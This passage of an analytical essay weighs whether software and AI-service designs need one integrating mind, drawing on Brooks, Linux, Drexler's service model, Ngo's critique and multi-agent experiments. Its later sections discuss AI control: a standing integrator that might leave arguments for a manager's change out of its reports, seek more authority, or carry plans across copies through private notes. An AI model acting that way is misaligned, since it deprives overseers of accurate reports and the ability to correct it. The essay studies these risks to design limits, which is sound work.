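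The researchers described the organisation behind each binary with eight measures, including the number of engineers who had edited it, the number of those who had since left the company, and the level of the lowest manager whose staff had made at least 75% of the edits. A small group clearly owned the binary if that manager was near the bottom of the hierarchy, whereas ownership was diffuse if only a senior executive qualified.

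They then built a statistical model on two-thirds of the binaries to predict which ones failed in the first six months after release, tested it on the remaining third, and repeated this with 50 random splits. The model found about 84% of the failure-prone binaries, and about 86% of those it flagged were failure-prone. It did better than five models based on the code and its testing. The best of those five, which used the amount of recent change to the code, found about 80% of the failure-prone binaries, and about 79% of those it flagged were failure-prone.

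This result is impressive, but one of the eight "organisational" measures is the number of edits, which the model of recent change also counted, so it is hard to know how much of the success came from the organisation. A difficult part of the system may also attract more engineers and have more failures without the engineers causing them. All the data come from one product.

In *Does distributed development affect software quality?* (2009), Bird, Nagappan and colleagues compared Windows Vista components developed at one site with those developed at several. They found a negligible difference in failures, which shrank further once they allowed for the number of developers. Some of the same researchers then studied Vista and Windows 7 in *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011). They found that components tended to fail more often when they had many contributors who had each made less than 5% of the changes,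 and less often when one person had made a large share.

So clear ownership of each module seems to go with fewer failures, even in a system that no one person could understand. This supports the view that modules are enough, but failures mostly measure correctness, and Vista could have had a responsible owner for every binary and still been confusing to use.

### The Internet and Unix

People often cite the Internet as a great system without an architect. Nobody approves new websites or decides which networks may join. Any network can join if it can carry packets, small blocks of data, in the common format of the Internet Protocol. Tim Berners-Lee could therefore add the World Wide Web in about 1990 without asking the people who ran the cables. A large community of engineers develops the standards in public documents, and their motto, which dates from 1992, is "rough consensus and running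 code".

The rules had identifiable authors, though, so the Internet is better evidence that a few people can write rules for millions than that nobody needs to write them. Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn published the basic design in 1974. David Clark, who coined the motto, had been the Internet's chief protocol architect for most of the 1980s. Jon Postel edited the series of documents in which the engineers published their standards from 1969 until he died in 1998.

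Unix, the operating system that Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie began at Bell Labs in 1969, also has a reputation as a loose collection of tools. Many programmers wrote its commands, each of which does a small job. The commands fit together because they share a convention of reading and writing text, so a user can send the output of one straight into another, even if they were written by different people who had never heard of each other. Thompson added this feature, the pipe, in 1973, after his colleague Doug McIlroy had argued for it for years.

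But the convention did not cover how to give the commands their options. To tell a command that commas separate a table's columns, a user types "-d" before the comma for cut, "-t" for sort, and "-F" for awk. Each choice is reasonable and works, but someone who has learned one still can't predict the others, which is how Brooks and Blaauw defined inconsistency. So Unix is coherent where it had a rule but often incoherent elsewhere. Brooks counted Unix as support for his own view, listing it in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet* among the exciting products that came from one or a few designing minds.

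### Raymond's bazaar

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, which the programmer Eric Raymond first presented in 1997, is the best-known argument for designing software without a central plan. Raymond had believed that important programs needed to be built like cathedrals, by small groups of experts working in isolation. Linux, an operating system that volunteers were writing over the Internet, seemed to him more like a noisy bazaar, yet it was stable and improving quickly.

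Raymond thought Linux succeeded because Linus Torvalds, who started it, released new versions very often and treated users as fellow developers. He argued that if enough people test and read a program, someone will soon find each bug and someone will see how to fix it.

He also had an answer to Brooks's law. Brooks assumed that everyone might need to talk to everyone else. In an open-source project, most contributors send their reports and changes to a small core group and have little to do with one another. Among 1,000 people there are 499,500 possible pairs. If ten of them form the core and each of the others deals with one core member, only 1,035 pairs need to communicate, 45 within the core and 990 between the core and the other contributors.

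Raymond tested the method on a mail program that became fetchmail. A user, Harry Hochheiser, sent him code that handed incoming messages to the computer's ordinary mail system. Raymond realised that this made much of his program unnecessary, and he deleted several features. He considered the handoff the most important design idea in the project.

That story could almost have come from Brooks, because although the idea came from a user, one person recognised what it meant for the entire program and had the authority to throw things out. Raymond also said that a group can't easily start a project in the bazaar style, because contributors first need something that runs and shows promise. In his view, the leader need not be a brilliant designer but must recognise good design ideas from others and be good at dealing with people. So Raymond argues more against a closed group of designers than against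 having a person in charge of the design.

### What Torvalds and the maintainers decide

The first version of Linux in 1991 had 45 components, and MacCormack and colleagues think Torvalds's early choices about its structure were critical to its success. Twenty years later, other people had written 95% of the code. Hundreds of maintainers now look after Linux's subsystems, such as a file system or the drivers for one kind of device. A developer usually sends a change to the relevant maintainer, who may reject it, ask for improvements or pass it on.

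Each release takes nine or ten weeks. Torvalds collects the accepted changes in about the first two weeks and spends the rest mostly getting people to fix problems. He has the final say on what goes into the official version, but he relies on the maintainers' judgement for almost all of it. According to the project's documentation, he personally selected only 112 of the more than 9,500 changes in one release from 2011.

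His firmest rule is that a new version must not break programs that worked on the old one. The project makes no such promise about interfaces inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Developers may change these at any time if they also fix all the code that depends on them. This is close to Brooks's division between architecture and implementation.

Torvalds also settles disputes that cross the boundaries between subsystems. In early 2025, Christoph Hellwig, who maintained the code that lets devices read and write memory directly, objected to a change that would let drivers written in Rust use it. He thought that having a second programming language would make the kernel much harder to maintain. Torvalds answered that maintainers could ignore Rust but could not control who used their interfaces. A maintainer could not have settled this alone, because allowing a second language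 affects the whole kernel.

In practice, then, Torvalds protects a few rules and otherwise does a job much like George Low's on Apollo.

### Brooks's replies

In 1975, Brooks thought that relying on programmers to work without seeing one another's parts was a "recipe for disaster", because the interfaces would never be perfect. In the 1995 edition he wrote that "Parnas was right, and I was wrong". He now saw information hiding as the only way to raise the level of software design, mainly because a program built this way is easier to change. He still thought that hiding what lies behind an interface can cause bugs if the programmers on either side understand the interface differently. The Mars Climate Orbiter, lost four years later, was an example.

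Brooks's concession to Parnas did not change his claim that a design should come from one mind, because Parnas's advice was about how to divide the inside of a system, while Brooks wanted an architect for what the user sees.

In *The Design of Design* (2010), Brooks accepted that the bazaar worked for Linux. He thought it worked mainly because the people who build such software also use it, so they know from experience what it should do and can tell when it does it. He doubted that the method would work as well for systems whose users and builders are different people. The programmers of a hospital's drug-dispensing system, for example, cannot learn from their own work what the nurses need.

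Linux also had the advantage of an existing design to follow, which strengthens Brooks's case. Torvalds set out to write a system like Unix, so the volunteers already knew roughly what it should do, and many could consult a manual. Like the later builders at Reims, they were mostly implementing an architecture that other people had designed. Many other open-source projects also start after the type of product has matured. AbiWord and Gnumeric, for example, appeared when people had been using word processors and spreadsheets for years. The success of such projects is poor evidence about how to design something without a model to copy.

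### Where the rules run out

A mistake in Parnas's own example shows how hard it is to write the first rules well. He specified the order in which the shifting module would list its titles, although no other module depended on it. This ruled out a version that produced the titles already in alphabetical order, which would have left the sorting module with nothing to do. He noticed only in hindsight and called it a design error. His program had only a few modules, so the makers of a large system should expect to find several unnecessary rules like this one.

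A rule is hard to correct once many people depend on it. The Internet Protocol of the 1970s allowed about 4.3 billion addresses, which seemed plenty. Engineers published a replacement with vastly more addresses, IPv6, in 1995, but three decades later many networks still rely on the old version. Because the Internet is open for anyone to join, nobody could make every network change at once, and each gained little by moving before the others.

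Some properties, such as speed, belong to no single module, and speed can get worse as the work is divided further. If a web page needs answers from 100 services, and each is independently slow 1% of the time, the chance that at least one keeps the user waiting is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Each service's owner can still truthfully report that it is fast 99% of the time, so the company needs someone to decide that the page should use fewer services or appear before the last ones have answered.

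Security is another. In 2018, researchers announced a flaw called Meltdown, which affected most of Intel's processors. To save time, these processors ran some instructions before checking that the program was allowed to run them, and threw away the results if it was not. But the discarded work changed which data the processor could fetch quickly. By timing its own reads of memory, a program could work out the contents of private memory. The processors still worked as their manuals described, because the manuals did not specify timing. The makers had hidden a design decision behind an interface, as Parnas advised, but its effect on timing exposed private data. To protect users, operating system maintainers had to make changes that slowed some programs.

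A good rule-writer could have turned some of these properties into rules. A company can give each service a time limit, as a chief engineer gives each satellite team a mass limit. But someone has to know that the property matters and notice when the limits no longer add up to an acceptable total, and module owners have no special reason to do either.

### Whether premise 2 is true

Brooks's critics think premise 2 is false. Thousands of people have built Linux and the Internet without any of them understanding the whole, and most never needed to consult the people in charge. When modules have clear owners, those owners can also settle many of the small questions that Brooks wanted to leave to one mind.

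The claim that someone must hold the whole design is stronger if that means choosing its main concepts and rules. In all the coherent systems here except the index program, which was too small to need much agreement, one person or a small group did this. Examples are IBM's architects, Cerf and Kahn, Thompson and Ritchie, and Torvalds. The closest thing to an exception is the programming language ALGOL 60. A committee of thirteen designed it, and many computer scientists admired it more than the languages that followed. Even there, one member, Peter Naur, wrote the draft the committee worked from and edited the final report.

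These examples are all famous successes, so they can't show that a large group of equals would fail. Nobody has compared groups that wrote their rules in different ways, and the studies of matched products and of Windows did not measure coherence. So the need for a few minds is unproven, and it is safer to call it a strong tendency than a law.

The cases also suggest that those minds are needed at the start, to choose the concepts and find out which parts depend on one another. They are needed again when a situation comes up that the rules don't cover, when a rule has to change, or when a property such as speed depends on every part. Between those times, the makers can mostly work alone. The minds can be different each time, provided that the later ones can find out what the earlier ones decided and why.

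## What an integrating AI agent would be, and whether AI services need one

A large design probably needs a few minds to choose its concepts and to decide cases the rules don't cover. Premise 4 of the argument for a unified agent is the stronger claim that, when AI services do the work, a single AI agent with lasting goals of its own fills this role and plans and directs everything. But a chief architect does several jobs, and a company that uses AI can give those jobs to different systems or leave some out. Whether premise 4 is true depends on which of those jobs keep a design coherent.

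### Five things a chief architect supplies

A chief architect can contribute five things to a project:

- *A record of the design.* The System/360 architects wrote the manual and logged their answers to the implementers' questions.
- *A view of the whole.* Someone who has read both the sales page and the terms of sale can see that one offers 30 days and the other 14.
- *Authority to settle conflicts.* Both refund periods are sensible, so someone has to choose one, and the makers of the parts have to accept the choice.
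- *Continuity over time.* An architect who chose 14 days in March can usually still explain the choice in September.
- *Lasting goals of his own.* He may want a good reputation, a promotion or a product he is proud of, and he goes on wanting these things after the project ends.

An integrating agent is an AI agent that has a view of the whole and the authority to settle conflicts. It needs to see the whole because pieces that pass inspection one at a time can still conflict with each other. It needs authority because noticing a conflict does not resolve it. It will usually also rely on a record, so that makers working separately can find out what has already been decided. Continuity matters if the work goes on long after the early decisions, though a good record might provide it.

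The case for lasting goals is less obvious. An architect who cares about a product will look for problems that nobody has asked him about. An AI service works only on request, but a company can request this search by having a service reread all the pieces whenever one changes and report any conflicts. The service then has a goal, but the company chose it, and it ends with the report, whereas a unified agent's goals would persist.

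### Five ways to arrange the work

We can test these distinctions on some possible arrangements, which supply the five things in different combinations:

| Arrangement | Record | View of the whole | Authority | Continuity | Lasting goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An architect writes the manual and leaves | Yes | Only while writing | Only on points in the manual | Only through the manual | No |
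| A model answers each question afresh, with the record in its context | Yes | Yes, if the record fits | Yes | Only through the record | No |
| A reviewer can reject work but not write it | Perhaps | Yes | Partly | Perhaps | No |
| Twenty copies of one model work with no shared record | No | No | No | No | No |
| A standing agent runs everything | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the architect leaves, the design should stay coherent on every point the manual covers, much as later builders at Reims could follow a dead architect's plan. But it will lose coherence as questions come up that the manual doesn't cover. Suppose the manual allows refunds for 14 days after purchase, and the company starts selling gift subscriptions. The sales page might count from the day the giver pays, and the payment system from the day the recipient signs up. This system has no unified agent, and once the architect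 leaves, it has no integrating agent either.

A model that answers each question afresh can settle the gift question if the company gives it the design record. It keeps no memory of the exchange, so the company has to add the answer to the record, as the System/360 architects did with their telephone log. Otherwise the model might give the help desk a different answer the next day. With that precaution, the product should stay mostly coherent. The main remaining risk is that a service may fail to raise a question when it should, so the company also needs to check the whole product regularly. The model is an integrating agent for a few minutes at a time, but it is not a unified agent, because it pursues nothing between questions.

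A reviewer that can only reject work will find the conflict between the refund policies but may have trouble ending it. Suppose it sends all four pieces back with a note that the refund terms must match, and each service then picks 14 or 30 days at random. The chance that all four agree is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight, so the company should expect about eight rounds. The reviewer could end this by rejecting everything except 14 days, but then it would be using its power to reject to design the policy. If the record already contains the refund period, the reviewer, though clearly not a unified agent, can do the job well without designing anything, because it only has to compare each piece with the record. Without such a record, whether the services agree depends largely on luck.

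Twenty copies of one model are the closest thing to a literal "one mind". They share the same training, so their writing will probably sound alike. But each copy decides from its own context. If one is told to write a persuasive sales page and another to protect the company from abuse, the first could reasonably choose 30 days and the second 14. Even with identical instructions, language models usually pick their words partly at random, so twenty copies could disagree about an arbitrary choice just as twenty programmers could about the cancel key. Unlike a human author, who remembers what she decided in chapter 1 when she writes chapter 2, the copies cannot see one another's decisions. The product will therefore probably be incoherent wherever a choice is arbitrary. The copies also don't form a unified agent, because nothing directs them.

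The standing agent is a unified agent by definition, and it should produce a coherent design as long as it can keep the whole design in view. But the coherence does not seem to come from its lasting goals. If the company instead gave it only the bounded task of keeping this product consistent until release, it would have the same information and authority and could make the same decisions. Even if each of the twenty copies had the lasting goal of making the product succeed, they would still choose different refund periods, because none would know what the others had chosen.

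### Recovering the reasons for earlier decisions

The model that answers questions afresh works in episodes, which are bounded runs that each begin with a supplied context and end when the task is done. A standing agent built on a language model is similar in that its context eventually fills up, and it then has to continue from a summary or its own notes. Either way, continuity over months depends on a written record. The standing agent's advantage is that, until its context fills, it still has details that nobody thought to write down.

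Those details are often the reasons for decisions. Suppose an agent sets the refund period at 14 days in a March episode. In a September episode, it has to design an annual subscription and finds only "14 days" in the record. If the reason was a law, the rule has to stay. If the payment company charges a fee for later refunds, the fee may be worth paying on a subscription that costs twelve times as much. If someone simply copied a competitor, the agent is free to reconsider the period. With only the number, it can't tell whether to keep the rule or change it.

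Recording every reason would help, but whoever writes the record cannot know which reasons will matter. If the record contains the right reason for 95% of decisions, and a change affects ten decisions, the next episode will have all ten reasons only about 60% of the time. A record of 2,000 decisions at 200 tokens each would also be 400,000 tokens long, and an agent must either read all of it before every task or search it. Reading it all uses context the agent needs for its work, and searching finds only what the agent thinks to look for.

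So the claim that a record can replace a lasting mind is strongest for products whose design people can explain in writing, and weaker for those that depend on a feel for the whole. Human projects have the same problem when an architect retires, but some colleagues usually remember the design.

### Integration as a bounded service

Drexler used engineering design to test whether services could do work that seems to need an agent. A system that designs things for people must model the world, make plans and discuss them with its clients, and these are the abilities that make advanced AI agents worrying. He divided the work into stages, starting with a service that talks with the client and turns words, sketches and gestures into an informal concept. Another service turns the concept into technical specifications, revisiting the objectives and constraints as it goes. The core of the system then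 generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications. A shared library keeps earlier designs for reuse, and experience with finished products informs later designs. People take part throughout, since finding out what they want is part of designing. No component has the task of improving itself or of bringing about some state of the wider world.

An agent that did the whole job alone would still have to perform all these steps internally, and Drexler remarked that "hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away". He also thought that coordinating a complex task takes only a little of the knowledge used inside it. For example, the manager of a chemical plant has to connect chemistry, finance and engineering but doesn't need to be able to do all three. This is close to Brooks's claim that an architect can decide what the user sees and leave the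 mechanism to others.

Drexler's design system supplies a record, a view of the whole, and people with the authority to choose. Scoring is its weakest stage for conceptual integrity. A system that generates and tests designs will find ones that do well on its tests, and conceptual integrity has no accepted measure. The system might therefore design a satellite that stays within its mass limit, but also a photo-editing program that confuses its users. One remedy would be to show half of a design to a model that hasn't seen it and score how well the model predicts the rest, though a design that a language model finds predictable may still puzzle people.

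Drexler also proposed a way to find the right service for each task. The system would represent tasks and services as points in a high-dimensional space, with similar ones close together, and pick the service nearest to the task. This might find a good translator for a Greek chemistry paper, but it would not have prevented the refund conflict, because the company had already chosen suitable services for all four pieces.

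Language models have since changed part of the argument. In 2019 Drexler expected specialised systems to do specialised work, and he argued that putting general ability into one agent would add complexity without much benefit. Now one language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. In 2023 Drexler accepted that this weakened his point considerably, though not decisively, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be more valuable than a group of task-focused agents with the same abilities. A general model can fill many of the narrow roles in such a group.

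### Open agencies

In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler recommended open agencies in place of opaque, unitary agents. In an open agency, some AI systems propose plans, others advise on which to choose, and others carry out the chosen plan in bounded steps that people can oversee. He pointed out that people already plan trips this way, with an AI system suggesting itineraries and then making only the bookings the traveller wants. He argued that the same pattern would work for much more consequential tasks.

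This suggests a way to get a coherent design without a permanent architect. Several models could each write a complete outline, and a person could choose one instead of merging the best parts of each. The design would then come from one model in one episode, as the best sketches in the System/360 competition each came from one small team. But an outline leaves many details open. If the company calls the model again to settle them, with its outline and the later decisions in its context, the problem of recovering reasons returns. The person choosing also has to understand the outlines well enough to tell a coherent one from one that merely reads well.

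A companion essay, *Role Architectures*, recommends giving language models episodic tasks, partly to keep them focused and predictable. *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* argues that current AI systems apply their intelligence when someone prompts them or gives them a role, because developers produce them by a process that differs from biological evolution. If this is right, a company can use a model as an architect without giving it an architect's ambitions. But the claim is about what current methods produce by default, and developers who train models on projects lasting months might get different behavior. *how and why to read drexler on ai* lists when people might still want agents among the questions Drexler has left underexplored.

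### Tasks that are hard to divide

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) summed up his objections as a dilemma in which more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

He argued in part that many complex tasks do not divide into separate subtasks. For example, while writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations, essays and his general knowledge, and changed as he wrote. He did not see how several services could share the work of understanding an idea, or how one service could understand it and pass that understanding to another that wrote the essay.

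An essay, however, is a bounded task. A single service could read the sources, write the essay and stop, and Drexler never required services to have narrow knowledge. Ngo's example therefore shows that some services have to be large. His point is stronger for an operating system or a long book, where no single episode can hold all the work and an impression has to last from one episode to the next. If people or models can put most of that impression into writing, a record is enough. If not, the work may need a long-running agent, though that agent need not have lasting goals of its own.

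Ngo had no objection to modules, but he thought that if people insisted on specifying each module's job, or even on understanding it, their system would lose to one whose parts had learned how to work together. He cited end-to-end training, in which developers train a whole system on the final result instead of building it in stages they designed. In a 2018 talk, Drexler had answered a similar question by asking what single reward could train one system in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots.

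Ngo has largely been right about knowledge, since one language model learned a great many subjects by learning to predict text. Training a system end to end to produce coherent designs would be harder, because developers would need a way to score coherence. Some researchers think a system of separate parts does better at a task while data and computing power are scarce, and a single trained system overtakes it when they are plentiful. By then, they think, people are using separate parts for harder tasks. If they are right, one model may soon write all four pieces of the product launch in one run, and companies will need integration for larger products instead.

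Ngo also considered the service that would combine all the others, which he called an overseer. It would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning, and probably arbitrarily long episodes to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them.

A company could try to avoid the long episodes by dividing the overseer too. One service would spend an hour writing a plan. Another would read the plan and the progress so far, take the next step, record the result and stop. But the plan itself could contain a lasting goal, such as gaining more subscribers every year by whatever means worked, and could call for a new run whenever the last one finished. The system as a whole would then behave like a unified agent, even though each run was bounded.

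The model that answers questions from a design record is therefore a safe example only if people set the goals in the record and the system cannot extend those goals or restart itself indefinitely. A company that wants to know whether it has built a unified agent has to examine the record and how the model is called, as well as the model itself.

Ngo expected Drexler to answer that the overseer could be made up of bounded services. Their real disagreement would then be about how well such a system could compete. Experiments with coordinators address that question more directly than further argument could.

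### Speed and the pressure to delegate

Both critics expected competition to push people out of the process. Ngo imagined a chief executive who can no longer improve on the strategy one AI system devises or on how another carries it out. The company no longer needs her, so it lets the AI systems run the business with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler had argued that senior people would keep control of strategy, because it moves slowly and a system that makes excellent decisions can offer people excellent options. Governments, for example, revise their nuclear strategy over decades, even though it includes plans for a very fast response. Drexler did regard Ngo's scenario as dangerous, and by Ngo's account he thought it more relevant than other threats.

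In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern criticised a different proposal, that AI systems should only supply information and leave every action to people. He objected partly on economic grounds, because if human approval takes half of a process's time, speeding up everything else can at most double its speed. He also described chess games in which people played with help from programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, players left most of the play to the programs but still helped a great deal by choosing among the suggested moves. From about 2007, wins increasingly resulted from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

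Gwern's economic point applies to integration if services produce conflicts faster than people can settle them. Suppose 1,000 services each raise one conflict a day, and a person needs five minutes to settle each one. Settling them all would take more than 83 hours a day, or the work of about eleven people, who would have to keep their decisions consistent with one another. Better design rules would reduce the number of conflicts, but the company would still be tempted to let an AI system handle the routine ones. It could reasonably do that, since the system would gain authority but no lasting goals.

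Gwern also argued that an AI system that can act will be more intelligent than one that cannot, because it can choose which data to examine and how long to think. His short proof is that an agent can match any tool by doing only what the tool does, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when not to act.

This is a good reason to let an integrator open files, run tests and question other services. It is not an argument against Drexler, because his AI services include agents such as self-driving cars. The proof also does not work for lasting goals. A unified agent could do whatever a bounded integrator does, but whether it would depends on its goals, and people choosing an architect care about goals as much as ability.

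### What is left of the fourth premise

Premise 4 seems false as a claim about what integration requires. A bounded integrating agent with a good record can supply everything on the list except lasting goals, and adding lasting goals does not help makers who lack the other four things. The critics give good reasons to think that an integrator for a very large product would need broad knowledge, freedom to act and perhaps a long working life, but they do not show that it would need goals beyond the product.

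A weaker version of the premise is still plausible, in which unified agents become common without being necessary. Companies may find that records lose too much information and that one long-running agent does better, and competition may lead them to give it more and more of the work. Training an agent for that job might also give it lasting goals that nobody intended.

### Whether a standing integrator brings back the danger

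Drexler's proposal reduces the risk that an AI system will gather power and resist correction. A capable agent with a goal that lasts for years has a reason to do both, because almost any such goal is easier to reach with more money and influence, and can be reached only if nobody changes it or switches the system off. A service that translates a document and stops has much less reason to do either.

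A standing integrator falls between the two. Suppose a company appoints an AI agent to keep its product coherent indefinitely. The agent reads everything, can overrule the other services, and remembers earlier disputes. The company may have given it no ambitions, but keeping the product coherent is a lasting goal. When a new manager wants to change the design, the agent might treat her as a source of incoherence and leave the best arguments for the change out of its reports. Human architects do this too, but with less information, because they cannot read every document in the company.

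An integrator asked how to prevent conflicts might also honestly conclude that the company should give it more authority. *Tools want to become agents* argues that an AI system looking for the best plan has to consider every resource its controller has, including the system itself, which is one of the most effective. The company can refuse, but it will find that harder if it relies on the same system to assess the alternatives.

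Doing without an integrator still leaves risks. A comment on *the open agency model* objects that a system can drift in directions nobody wants even if every component is ethical, as corporations full of good people sometimes do. It also notes that the goals of corporations and ant colonies can be notoriously hard to change, although neither is a single agent. Drexler himself warned that connected services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents without an appointed coordinator had organised themselves. An integrator that people have appointed and can inspect may be safer than one that emerges unnoticed.

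Much therefore depends on the limits a company sets, including limits on the integrator's authority. The integrator could be allowed to settle conflicts between parts within a design that people have approved, but not to change its own instructions, start new services or spend money. Anyone affected could appeal to a person, as participants in the System/360 meetings could appeal to the project manager. The integrator's authority would still tend to grow in practice if people began approving its decisions without reading them.

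The company could also limit the integrator's lifetime by appointing it for one release or one conflict, then starting again with a fresh copy. Drexler listed restarting a system from a saved state among the ways to control what it retains. But a short lifetime does little good if each copy leaves private notes for the next, because a plan can then continue across many copies.

The limit on hidden memory may therefore matter most. Everything that passes from one episode to the next should go into a record that people and other systems can read and edit. A company could test this by giving the record to a different model and asking it to take over. If the new model can continue the design, the old one probably did not rely much on hidden memory. If it cannot, the old integrator may have relied on hidden memory, or it may just have written poor notes. The test would also miss a harmful plan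 written openly into the record, so someone still has to read the record.

The reviewer should be a different model from the integrator. Drexler considered diversity among AI systems essential to independent checks, and a second copy of the integrator would likely overlook the same things.

Under these limits, fresh copies lose details, and an integrator without the power to change the design has to wait for someone who has it. For the photo-editing program, the delay might be a few hours, which would do little harm. A company whose rivals let a standing agent decide everything would find it harder to keep the limits, even if its managers agreed with every reason for them.

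## Experiments comparing single agents, coordinators, peers and shared records

Drexler and his critics disagree partly about how well a group of bounded services can compete with one agent that does everything. Since late 2025, researchers have tested this by giving the same tasks to agents arranged in different ways and counting how many each arrangement completes.

### The arithmetic of checking

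Simple probability gives a reason to expect a coordinator who checks the work to help. Suppose a product has ten parts, and the service that makes each part has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that the product has at least one faulty part is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If a checker reads every part, catches 80% of the errors and has them fixed, the chance of an error in each part falls to 1%, and the chance of a faulty product falls to about 10%.

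The benefit is smaller for larger products. With 100 parts, the whole is faulty more than 99% of the time without the checker and still 63% of the time with it. The calculation also assumes the checker catches these errors as often as any others. A copy of the model that made the parts might catch only 40% of them, which would leave the ten-part product faulty about 26% of the time.

A checker that reads one part at a time also can't find contradictions between parts that are each sound on their own, such as a 30-day refund on the sales page and a 14-day refund in the terms of sale. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) gives a programming example in which one agent renames a field that programs use to exchange data while another writes code that uses the old name. The two changes merge without warning, but the combined program doesn't work.

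Ten parts form 45 pairs. If each pair has a 1% chance of clashing, at least one pair clashes about 36% of the time. With the errors that the checker missed included, the whole is faulty about 42% of the time. If the checker could also compare every pair and catch 80% of the clashes, that figure would fall to about 17%.

To find a clash between two parts, a checker needs both in its context, or a design record to compare each part with. For ten parts, using a record would take ten comparisons instead of 45, but the checker would find only clashes over decisions that the record contains. Even a checker that compares every pair could miss a problem that involves all the parts at once, such as a satellite's total mass.

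### Five arrangements on the same budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In the simplest, agents worked separately and a final step joined their results without comparing them, much as the photo-editing company published its four pieces. In the others, agents worked under a coordinator, debated as peers, or did both. The researchers tested all five arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. One model was no longer available for two of the sets, which left 260 combinations. They kept the instructions and tools the same, and gave each group the same total computing budget as the single agent.

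The table shows the best and worst groups on five of the task sets. The changes are relative, so +80.8% means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Success rate of one agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (coordinator) | +57% (separate agents) |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (peers) | −35% (separate agents) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (peers) | −11% (separate agents) |
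| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −2.1% (coordinator and peers) | −14.9% (separate agents) |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (coordinator and peers) | −70.0% (separate agents) |

On the sixth set, which involved administering computers by typing commands, separate agents did slightly better than a single agent, and the group with a coordinator did 19% worse. Across all six sets, the groups did about as well on average as a single agent (−0.3%).

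The financial tasks were easy to divide. One agent could look into regulation and news, a second could read the company's filings and a third could assess the effects on its operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks were short sequences in which each step depended on the one before. To make a wall of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks to the crafting grid and made the wall. A coordinator split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents. The first two jobs took almost no work, but the agents spent much of their budget on messages about them.

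The budget was small, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, while Anthropic's research subagents can each use tens of thousands. Companies often divide work among agents because it is too large for one context, and they expect to pay more for it. The study therefore shows whether a group is a better use of the same budget on a fairly short task, but not whether a group could finish work too large for one agent.

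The study does contain some evidence that comparing agents' results helps. Groups with a coordinator or peer debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents. Single agents contradicted themselves in 12% to 19% of cases, compared with 9.1% for groups with a coordinator and 16.8% for separate agents whose work was never compared. But the groups with a coordinator didn't finish more tasks. Across the whole study, they succeeded 46.3% of the time and single agents 46.6%.

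### What the error figures measure

The study's best-known numbers are its "error amplification" factors of 17.2 for separate agents and 4.4 for agents under a coordinator. Readers can easily mistake these for failure rates. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that errors increase "only" by a factor of four with a central coordinator.

Kim and colleagues estimated these factors from execution traces, the step-by-step logs of what the agents did, to measure the extra work that coordination failures caused. Failure rates could not have risen that much, because single agents already failed about 53% of the time and no group could fail even twice as often. The researchers calculated the ratio of failure rates separately and found that groups failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The traces still suggest that mistakes spread further when nobody checks them, but error amplification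 by itself did not significantly predict success once the researchers allowed for other features of the arrangements.

They also built a statistical model to predict how well an arrangement would perform. Its R², the share of variation in results it explained, was 0.373 on data it had not seen. A simpler version that used only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so detailed measurements of coordination added very little. The full model was better at ranking arrangements than at predicting their scores, and it picked the best one in 87% of the cases held back for testing.

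The most robust finding was that groups help less when a single agent is already good at the task. Kim and colleagues put the threshold at a single-agent success rate of about 45%, and this rule correctly predicted whether groups would help in 94% of cases on the software and computer administration tasks. They call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle" in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. That caution is sensible, because each arrangement attempted only 20 tasks in each of those two sets, and because the Minecraft and finance results depended heavily on whether the work could be divided.

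The experiments also used 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models succeed alone on more of these tasks, so by the same rule they would benefit less from working on them in a group. But companies will presumably give newer models harder tasks, on which a single agent may again fall below the threshold.

### Two agents in the same code

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks chosen because the agents' work was likely to collide, a criterion Kim and colleagues did not use. Each of its 652 tasks takes a real open-source program and two new features for it. Programmers had designed the features to work together and confirmed that they did by building a version with all of them, but in most cases the obvious ways of adding the two would collide in the same code. Two agents each received one feature and could message each other, but neither could see the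 other's copy of the program. The researchers then merged the changes, and the pair succeeded only if both features passed their tests.

Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at adding two features about 25% of the time. A single agent that added both succeeded about twice as often. In a small trial on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this fall would have happened anyway if each extra agent brought another feature that had to work. A rate of 68.6% for two features implies about 83% for each, which would give 57% for three and 47% for four, well above the actual rates.

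Letting the agents send each other messages did not make them succeed significantly more often, though they spent up to a fifth of their steps on it. The messages did reduce the number of merge conflicts, where both agents had edited the same lines. Pairs in which an agent sent a plan in the first message had such conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the others.

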